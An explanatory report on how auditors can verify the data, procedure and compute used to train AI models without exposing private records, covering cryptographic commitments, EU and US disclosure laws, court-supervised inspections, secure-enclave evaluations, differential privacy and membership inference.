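# Data privacy and the verification of how AI models were trained

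## What do auditors need to know about training, and why is it kept secret?

The verification of AI training is the study of how a model's developer can show others which data, training procedure and amount of computation it used. Regulators, courts, customers and foreign governments all have reasons to ask. Much of the evidence that would answer their questions is material someone has a reason to withhold, such as patient records, a company's data recipe or the details of a military system.

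The trainer (cryptographers say "prover") is the party that trained the model and makes a claim about how it did so. The auditor (the "verifier") checks the claim, and may be a regulator, a court's expert, an independent evaluator or a foreign inspector. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved tug-of-war between the two, in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy.

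### Training in outline

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and an architecture, which is the fixed recipe for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. They usually start out random. The trainer's software takes a small portion of the data, called a batch, and measures how wrong the model's predictions on it are. That measure is the loss. The software then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves every weight a little the other way:

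$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_{B_t}(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update with each new batch. Most large runs use a somewhat more complex rule that also takes into account gradients from earlier steps.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small language model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), in 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. Current models are far larger. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two fully open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The smaller one was trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, in addition to the 15 trillion used for its predecessor.

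Training uses randomness in several places, notably to set the starting weights and the order of the data. A computer generates this randomness from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Anyone who has the seeds, data, code and settings can therefore repeat a run, apart from small discrepancies from the hardware. To keep the order of the data intact, the Apertus team froze the list of datasets before each stage of training. Its software computes the sampling plan from the full list, so a change midway would have silently repeated or skipped documents.

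Trainers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Choi and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps. The checkpoints, data order, settings and seeds make up the training record. Most of what an auditor could want to know is in this record or can be worked out from it.

Little of that record reaches the public. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families, all with publicly downloadable weights. It applied 24 criteria from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Thirty-seven releases came with an adequate statement of the size of the training data, but only three came with a breakdown by subject area and only two with a full account of the compute used in the final training run. These releases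 come from the more open developers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which compares open and closed releases, reports that a model offered only through an online interface typically comes with none of this information.

### What an auditor may want checked

Laws require some claims about how a model was trained, and others arise under contracts or treaties. The claims that come up in practice fall into five types.

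- The trainer used certain data. A developer may say, for instance, that it included examples meant to make the model safer, and it has an incentive to overstate how many.
- The trainer did not use certain data, such as pirated books, patient records without a legal basis, or the questions of a test on which the model later scores well.
- The trainer followed the declared procedure: these filters, these settings, this many steps from this starting point.
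- The computation stayed under a limit. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor can derive the compute from the size of the dataset. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which puts their own run near $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations.
- The trainer applied a privacy protection, such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result.

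An honest trainer can make false claims about its data by mistake. The Apertus team had to throw away its first attempt at the opening stage of training its 8-billion-weight model. The text for that run was scattered across personal directories with no single list of contents, so the launch scripts left out the high-quality English web pages, the mathematics and the code. The learning rate was also wrong. The team caught the omission because the model's text abilities got worse. If the omission had done less damage, the team might not have noticed it and might have published a false description of its data.

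The second claim on the list, that the trainer did *not* use something, is much harder to establish than the first. The trainer can show that a record was used by pointing to the training step that used it, which the auditor can inspect, but showing that a record was not used requires accounting for every step and for whatever happened before the first one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains on a privately scraped dataset first and on the declared data afterwards. Every entry in the log of the second phase would be true, but the log would not show that the scraped data had been used.

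Experiments by Choi and colleagues support this. One of their tests relies on the fact that a model briefly memorizes the data it has just seen, so an auditor can check whether a declared batch was used at the declared point in training. When the researchers added 50% more undeclared data to a stretch of training, this test did not detect it, because an auditor cannot test for data they don't know about. A check on how far the weights had moved did detect the addition, but modest additions would escape both checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which may involve very little text.

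Liu and Sharma's software writes a fingerprint of every batch into a tamper-evident chain as training proceeds, and anyone who holds a particular text can then look for it there. Checking that a text was left out then depends on whether the chain is complete. This is progress, but the result is only as reliable as the evidence for completeness. In the fast version of their system, that evidence depends partly on the assumption that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. A fingerprint also matches only the exact wording, so a search would miss a translation or paraphrase.

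Auditors cannot get around the problem by working backwards from the finished model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the test generally cannot soundly prove even that a record was used, because nobody can measure how often it would give a positive result for a model that was not trained on that record. A negative result does not prove that the record was left out, because the model may have been trained on it without memorising it.

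In September 2026, a dispute arose over the AI company Anthropic's announcement that its AI agents had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. A University of Copenhagen scientist responded that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, Anthropic's model, and that the finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. The scientist did not allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Still, to test Anthropic's claim that it had not trained Claude on the transcripts, an outsider would need evidence about everything that went into the model.

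### Whose secrets they are

The simplest approach would be for the trainer to give auditors the whole training record. But this could expose the secrets of at least three different parties, and the obstacle to sharing the record depends on whose secret is at risk.

The privacy of personal data belongs to the people the data describe, so the trainer has no right to waive it to make an audit easier. The accuser may face the same constraint. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a bank that suspects another company of training a model on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank would have to disclose the records, which may itself breach European data protection law.

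The mix of training data, the architecture and the weights are the developer's trade secrets. The concern about disclosing them is real, although companies also have an obvious motive to call everything a trade secret. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access through an online interface has allowed outsiders to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data from it and copy some of its abilities into another model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want much deeper audits than companies now permit, but they accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. They suggest arrangements familiar from other industries, such as showing certain material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

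That remedy works poorly for state secrets. Choi and colleagues raise the case of countries that develop militarily significant AI systems and do not trust each other's claims about them. Here the inspector works for the country the secret must be kept from, and no court has the authority over both sides to enforce a non-disclosure agreement.

A method of checking can protect one of these secrets while exposing another. Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, is a good test case. It was trained on de-identified records of 57 million people in England, and both the records and the model stayed in a computing environment controlled by the National Health Service, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2025) objected that the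 training had used family doctors' data intended for Covid research. NHS England paused the project, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. The complaint was about the purpose the data was used for, and a secure environment does not show which records went into training or whether anyone had approved them for that use.

Suppose a hospital had to prove that a model of this kind was trained only on properly cleared records. It could open its training record to an auditor, as Choi and colleagues propose. Their method assumes an auditor who may see the data, weights and code and will keep them safe, so one more party would have access to the patients' records. Or the hospital could use the protocol that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. It relies on zero-knowledge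 proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The protocol would hide the patients' data and the weights but reveal the model's architecture. A public hospital might accept that, but a company that had built the model for the hospital might object strongly.

Even a perfect proof reveals the answer to the auditor's question, and sometimes that answer should itself stay secret, so someone has to vet the questions as well as the cryptography. For example, if a dataset covers only cancer patients and the auditor asks whether a named person is in it, a truthful "yes" discloses that person's diagnosis.

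### Fixing the data without showing them

Nearly every verification method needs a way to stop the trainer from changing its claims about training later. The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

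A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short published fingerprint that fixes data or weights in advance without revealing them. *ZKBoost* (2026) explains that a commitment must bind the trainer to one value and hide that value from everyone else. A hash alone binds the trainer well, but it may not hide data that has few possible values. If a record contains only a date of birth and a yes-or-no diagnosis, for example, a reader can hash every possible combination and see which one matches. The usual fix is to attach a long random number to each record before hashing it.

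With a large dataset the trainer will want to commit to everything at once and later reveal single records. A Merkle tree makes this possible. Take four records, A, B, C and D, each with its own random number $r$, and a hash function $H$:

$$h_A = H(A, r_A), \quad h_B = H(B, r_B), \quad h_C = H(C, r_C), \quad h_D = H(D, r_D)$$

$$h_{AB} = H(h_A, h_B), \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C, h_D), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{AB}, h_{CD})$$

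The trainer publishes only the root, before training begins. Months later, the auditor asks to see the third record. The trainer hands over C, its random number $r_C$, and the two hashes $h_D$ and $h_{AB}$. The auditor uses these to compute $h_C$, then $h_{CD}$, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C is the record the trainer committed to, because an altered C would produce a different root. The auditor learns nothing about A, B and D except hashes, and the random numbers prevent the auditor from using those hashes to guess the records.

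The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. Four records needed two, and 57 million would need 26, which take up less than a kilobyte. Merkle trees are also the standard way to commit to weights and to the intermediate results of a computation, as in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

Proving that a record is absent is harder. Suppose the trainer has sorted the four records by patient number: 11, 24, 37 and 52. To show that patient 30 is missing, the trainer reveals records 24 and 37 and shows that they are next to each other in the tree. This works if the auditor has some assurance that the whole list is in order, but it exposes two patients who had nothing to do with the question. More advanced cryptography can avoid exposing them.

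A commitment also doesn't show that its contents are genuine or that the trainer used them. A trainer can commit to a clean dataset and train on another. Proofs of training are meant to show that the trainer used the committed data, but they don't show that the data is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes an authentic dataset, as does the earlier work it builds on, and leaves it to trusted sources or additional proofs to ensure authenticity.

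### Soundness, privacy and cost

A verification method is sound if a false claim almost never passes. The chance that one passes depends on how much of the training was falsified. The training run of Choi and colleagues, for example, has 18 stretches of 1,000 steps. Suppose an auditor picks three of them at random, reruns them and always recognises a false one. If the trainer has falsified nine stretches, the auditor will miss all of them about 10% of the time. If the trainer has falsified only one, the auditor will miss it 83% of the time. To be certain of catching a single false stretch, the auditor must rerun all 18. A verification method also needs completeness, which means that an honest trainer passes, because a method that rejected everyone would still be perfectly sound.

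Privacy, the second criterion, concerns what the auditor learns beyond the answer. Tan and colleagues divide the field by whether the auditor may see the training data at all. The possibilities range from giving the auditor the complete training record to the ideal of a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only the answer. As the hospital example showed, the degree of privacy means little unless we also specify whose secret is being protected.

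The third criterion is how much computation the auditor and the trainer must do. An auditor who reran every training run in full would come close to perfect soundness without exotic cryptography. But Choi and colleagues observe that a government working this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers it supervised combined. Cryptographic proofs shift most of the work to the trainer, and they require a lot of it because training is long and partly random, and each step depends on the one before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training as orders of magnitude more complex than producing a single answer. Tan and colleagues estimate that a step-by-step proof of training for VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They can prove one measured property of the finished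 model, an indicator of how well it will handle new data, in 89 minutes, but that proof does not show how the trainer arrived at the model.

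## What does the law require to be shown, and how do auditors see it today?

The laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly require developers to make statements about training, and they let some officials check those statements. None of the laws described below requires a developer to commit to its data before training, or to prove that the declared data produced the model. When outsiders have examined training data, they have usually done so in a supervised room under a confidentiality order.

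### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, sets the most detailed duties. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, although the developer may argue otherwise. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights crosses this threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. The developer calculates its training compute itself, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Whether compute is a good measure of risk is disputed.

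Every developer of a general-purpose model, whatever its size, must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

- For free public datasets, the developer names each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on).
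- For web pages that the developer collected itself, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only that such licences exist and what type of data they cover.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if the datasets are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
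- For data from its own users, it answers yes or no and describes the services the data came from.

A large newspaper could probably find its domain in such a summary, but the owner of a small website probably could not, because the site would be among the 90% of domains that are not listed. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary. If a data broker had sold a patient's records, the patient would at best find a general description of the broker's dataset.

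The template reveals just as little about quantity. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box spans a factor of 10,000. A 70-billion-weight model in the top box might have used anything from about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations upwards, so a reader could not tell from the summary whether it passed the $10^{25}$ threshold. The Commission left the exact mix of data out of the template to protect trade secrets.

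The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. If not, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether the developer used any specific content, so a dispute over whether a particular book was in the data goes to the courts or to mediation.

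Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries and found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several had released updated models since the duty took effect in August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty applied.

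Regulators can obtain more information than the public. The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation on where the training data came from, how they were selected and the computation used, and to hand it over on request. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can demand further information, and this power took effect on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

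For such an evaluation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch what the evaluators test. Experts must be independent of the developer, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with that developer or another in at least the previous 12 months.

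Training data do not appear in that list. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes them, since some employees work with the data every day. But the Commission has the power to request access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a developer could reply that a dataset is not part of a model. By contrast, for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 74 of the Act explicitly gives authorities full access to the training data where their task requires it.

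In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI *systems*, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials may enter the company's premises, examine and copy data, and order the company to retain whatever they need to assess compliance. The retention order may be the most useful of these powers to an auditor who wants a training record, because a company can otherwise delete checkpoints and logs once it no longer needs them.

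These powers cover only the duties on systems. The amendment did not change the duties of general-purpose model developers in Articles 53 and 55, which include the training summary. Officials may also enter premises only within the EU, so inspectors would have to request any training records that a company keeps in the United States.

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who handles this material to keep it confidential, especially trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These safeguards make it easier for a developer to share its files with them. They also mean the public will often have to accept the regulator's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

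### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also state in the summary whether they bought or licensed the datasets and when they collected the data.

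AB 2013 is stricter than the EU template in one respect: it explicitly requires developers to disclose information about personal data in their training sets. But it does not establish an inspector or set a penalty of its own, and developers can comply with general descriptions. Even so, at the end of 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

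The second law, SB 53, took effect on the same day and covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must publish a report before they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Neither document has to list the training data or state the total compute. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027.

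Under all these laws, the developer's own report comes first. The difference lies in who can compare the report with what happened in training.

| Duty | What the developer provides | Who can look behind it |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification above $10^{25}$ operations | Its own estimate of compute | The Commission, by requesting documents or evaluating the model |
| EU public summary | Main sources and broad size ranges | The AI Office checks the form, but not whether specific content was used |
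| EU technical documentation | Origin of data, selection methods, compute | The AI Office, on request |
| California AB 2013 | High-level description of datasets | No designated inspector |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and release report | The state attorney general, who can sue |

A false report carries some risk even if nobody inspects the data, because an employee may expose it or a lawsuit may reveal the records. But such exposure works best against deliberate lies that several people know about, and it would not have caught an honest mistake like the Apertus team's.

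### Data protection law pulls both ways

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a training set contains information about identifiable people. The organisation responsible for the data must be able to demonstrate that it complies, which gives it a reason to keep detailed records. The GDPR also gives data protection authorities a stronger right to see training data than the AI Office has over general-purpose models. Article 58 allows them to access all the personal data they need for their work, and the premises where an organisation processes that data.

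But the GDPR also requires organisations to collect and share no more personal data than they need for their purpose, to keep it no longer than necessary, and in many cases to erase a person's data on request. Auditors must follow these rules too. The amended AI Act confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, so a regulator or expert who copies a training set takes on legal duties towards everyone whose personal data it contains.

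The conflict with soundness can be put in numbers. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 10 million patient records, and 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, lacked the necessary clearance. An auditor reads $n$ records chosen at random and can recognise an uncleared one on sight. If $f$ is the share of uncleared records, the chance of missing all of them is approximately

$$(1-f)^n$$

An auditor who read 5,000 records would miss the problem about 61% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one uncleared record, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 records, almost all of them from patients whose data the hospital had used properly. If violations were rarer, the auditor would have to read even more of these patients' records.

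Erasure creates a different difficulty because nobody can repeat the exact training step that used a record after a patient has had it deleted. The hospital can keep the deleted record's hash, so the other records will still match the published root. The GDPR does allow an organisation to refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation, and a retention order from the AI Office would probably count as such an obligation.

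This conflict arose in the United States in May 2025, when a court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The newspaper wanted to preserve evidence, and OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. The general obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. The order covered records of how people used the model, not how it was trained, but an order to preserve a training set full of personal data would raise the same problem.

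Even the weights may fall under the GDPR. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since it may be possible to extract some of the data from it. If a model does contain personal data, giving its weights to an auditor also discloses that data. The rules may change, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July 2026 that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

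### Inspection under a court's supervision

Outsiders have gotten some of their closest looks at commercial training data through copyright lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Authors who sue a company they suspect of training on their books can therefore ask to see the training set.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a group of authors, the two sides agreed on a procedure in September 2024. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the training data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They had to show identification and sign a visitor log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could not bring in phones, cameras or their own computers. They could take notes and transfer them to another device under supervision, but they could not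 copy any of the data.

This procedure can show that a particular work is in the files, but it can show much less reliably that a work is absent, because the lawyers can search only the files that OpenAI puts on the computer. They also cannot independently confirm that the model was trained on those files, because OpenAI published no fingerprint of its data before training that they could check the files against.

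The process is also slow and fragile. In the New York Times case, the newspapers' lawyers searched OpenAI's data and stored their results on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI itself provided and ran. The lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours on the search when OpenAI's engineers erased their work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said they couldn't use it to trace where the articles had gone. They said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change in settings that the newspapers had requested.

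Courts can question people, an ability most technical methods lack. Lawyers can read internal messages and take testimony under oath, and a judge can punish a company that hides evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The model's weights alone could not have shown where the company got the books or why it kept them.

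The European Commission uses similar restrictions when it shares evidence with a company it is investigating. It gives full access to the file only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, sometimes only at its own premises, and they may not pass the contents to their client. This can work for a handful of major cases, but *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems (2025)* argues that routine scrutiny will need technical infrastructure that can handle many more.

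### Letting code look at the data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tested a different arrangement. Both sides inspect a program before it runs on data that neither side shows the other, and only the agreed result comes out. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

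Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions. Each also provided a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. They then encrypted the real model and questions and sent them to a secure enclave, a protected area of a cloud computer. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed report of the software it had loaded. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

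Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. Human review was the slow part, even with everyone on the same call. The trial showed that two organisations could carry out such a procedure together, although reviewing more complex code would presumably take much longer.

The trial used GPT-2, a model that has been public since 2019, and its test data were five rows from a public dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the central goal of protecting both organisations' real confidential material. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, overstates the trial by writing that the code ran on private data from multiple organisations and that the approach could be applied at scale today.

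A second project, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), came closer. It tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, on unpublished questions. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one evaluation, using questions from the industry consortium MLCommons about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions. The project aimed to keep Google's weights hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google, which could otherwise have trained later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

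A simple code review is not enough when the code is secret, so the researchers also proposed letting a company redact parts of its code. The hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's model depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. AVERI went ahead knowing that it therefore could not inspect all the code or have it checked against the list.

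AVERI had to trust Google in other ways too. Google owned the model, the enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could inspect some of the system software, but they could not rebuild it and confirm that they got an identical copy. Relying on Google this much may be acceptable when the main concern is accidental leakage of test questions, but it would be a weak basis for an audit of a company suspected of lying.

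Both projects tested finished models, not training data. In principle, the same arrangement could help the bank that suspects another company of training on its stolen customer records. The bank could load its records and the company its training set, and only the number of matches would be revealed, so neither side would have to show its data to the other. But the result would apply only to the dataset the company chose to load. If that dataset was incomplete, the answer would be wrong even though the attestation was genuine.

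Harack's longer-term proposal addresses this gap. The trainer's hardware would produce commitments while the original computation ran, and the two sides would later check the data against those commitments in a secure data centre they oversee jointly. He thinks today's secure hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets that a major power is determined to steal. He estimates that a more robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

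## Does differential privacy stop an auditor from telling what a model was trained on?

Differential privacy (DP) limits what an auditor can learn about any single training record by testing the finished model. An auditor who cannot inspect the training data may still be able to run such tests through an online interface or on public weights. Strict DP settings make it almost impossible to tell from the model whether the trainer used a particular patient's record. The limit is much weaker for a whole dataset, and it does not apply to an auditor who can look at the data.

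### What the guarantee covers

DP compares two runs of the same training procedure on datasets $D$ and $D'$, which are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Because training is partly random, each dataset could produce many different models, some more probable than others. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible results,

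$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For example, $S$ could be the set of all models that correctly complete a sentence about Mrs Smith's diagnosis. Ignoring $\delta$, adding her record to the data can make such a model at most 1.11 times as likely if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.72 times if $\varepsilon$ is 1, and almost 3,000 times if $\varepsilon$ is 8. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so the same limits apply to removing her record.

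The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for cases where the first limit fails. It should be smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could satisfy the definition.

The trainer decides what counts as one record, such as an image, a patient's complete history or a block of text. The same $\varepsilon$ protects a patient far better if a record is the whole history than if it is a single visit. Whichever unit the trainer chooses, Abadi and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds even against someone who has the weights, knows the training procedure and controls all the other records.

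### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of the ordinary training update (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent). In the version that Abadi and colleagues describe, each step of training goes as follows:

1. The software draws a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
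3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, the software shrinks it to length $C$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, divides by the batch size and moves the weights.
5. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, which the trainer can keep within a budget.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$ and $n_B$ for the batch size, the update is

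$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n_B} \left( \sum_{i \in B_t} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

Suppose $C$ is 1. Clipping leaves an ordinary record's gradient of length 0.4 unchanged and shortens a very unusual record's gradient from length 5 to 1, so no record can shift the sum by more than 1. With $\sigma = 4$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation four times that maximum, so an observer can hardly tell whether any one record contributed.

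The running total depends on the method used to calculate it. Abadi and colleagues describe a run with 10,000 steps, 1% of the records in each batch, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The best earlier method gave an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.34 for this run, and their own gave 1.26. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) reports a more extreme case, a classifier with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 under a modern analysis and 8,421 under the simplest one. A stated $\varepsilon$ is therefore an upper bound on leakage that depends on the trainer's analysis, and the real leakage may be much smaller.

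### How well membership inference works without DP

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to membership inference. One of the datasets used in the tests contained hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

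Most versions of the test work because a model tends to have a lower loss on text it has trained on. But some text is easy for any model to predict, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that the model trained on it. The strongest tests therefore train many "reference" models, some with the text in question and some without it, and check which group the suspect model resembles.

Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how well a strong test works on language models with up to 1 billion weights (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). When they trained the language models in a typical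 way, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made records easier to detect. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

An auditor of a commercial model could not afford thousands of reference models and would have to use cheaper tests. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on open models with up to 32 billion weights, using training texts and outside texts that were closely matched in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68, and the average scores stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion weights. Deliberately mismatching the two sets of texts changed the AUC of some tests by as much as 0.42. This suggests that many impressive earlier results came from differences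 between the texts, such as their dates, rather than from any trace of training. Even these tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which a chat window does not show.

Membership inference works much better on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) identified 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model, while wrongly flagging 1% of texts outside the fine-tuning data. The best previous method identified 17.5% under the same conditions. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own records therefore has more reason to use DP than the figures for large general models suggest.

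Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can measure how often the test gives false positives, and even a high AUC does not answer this objection. One common way to estimate the rate is to run the test on texts written after the model's training ended, but these texts also differ from the training data in subject matter. Another is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but other people quote and discuss the published version, so a model may predict it better without having trained on the article itself.

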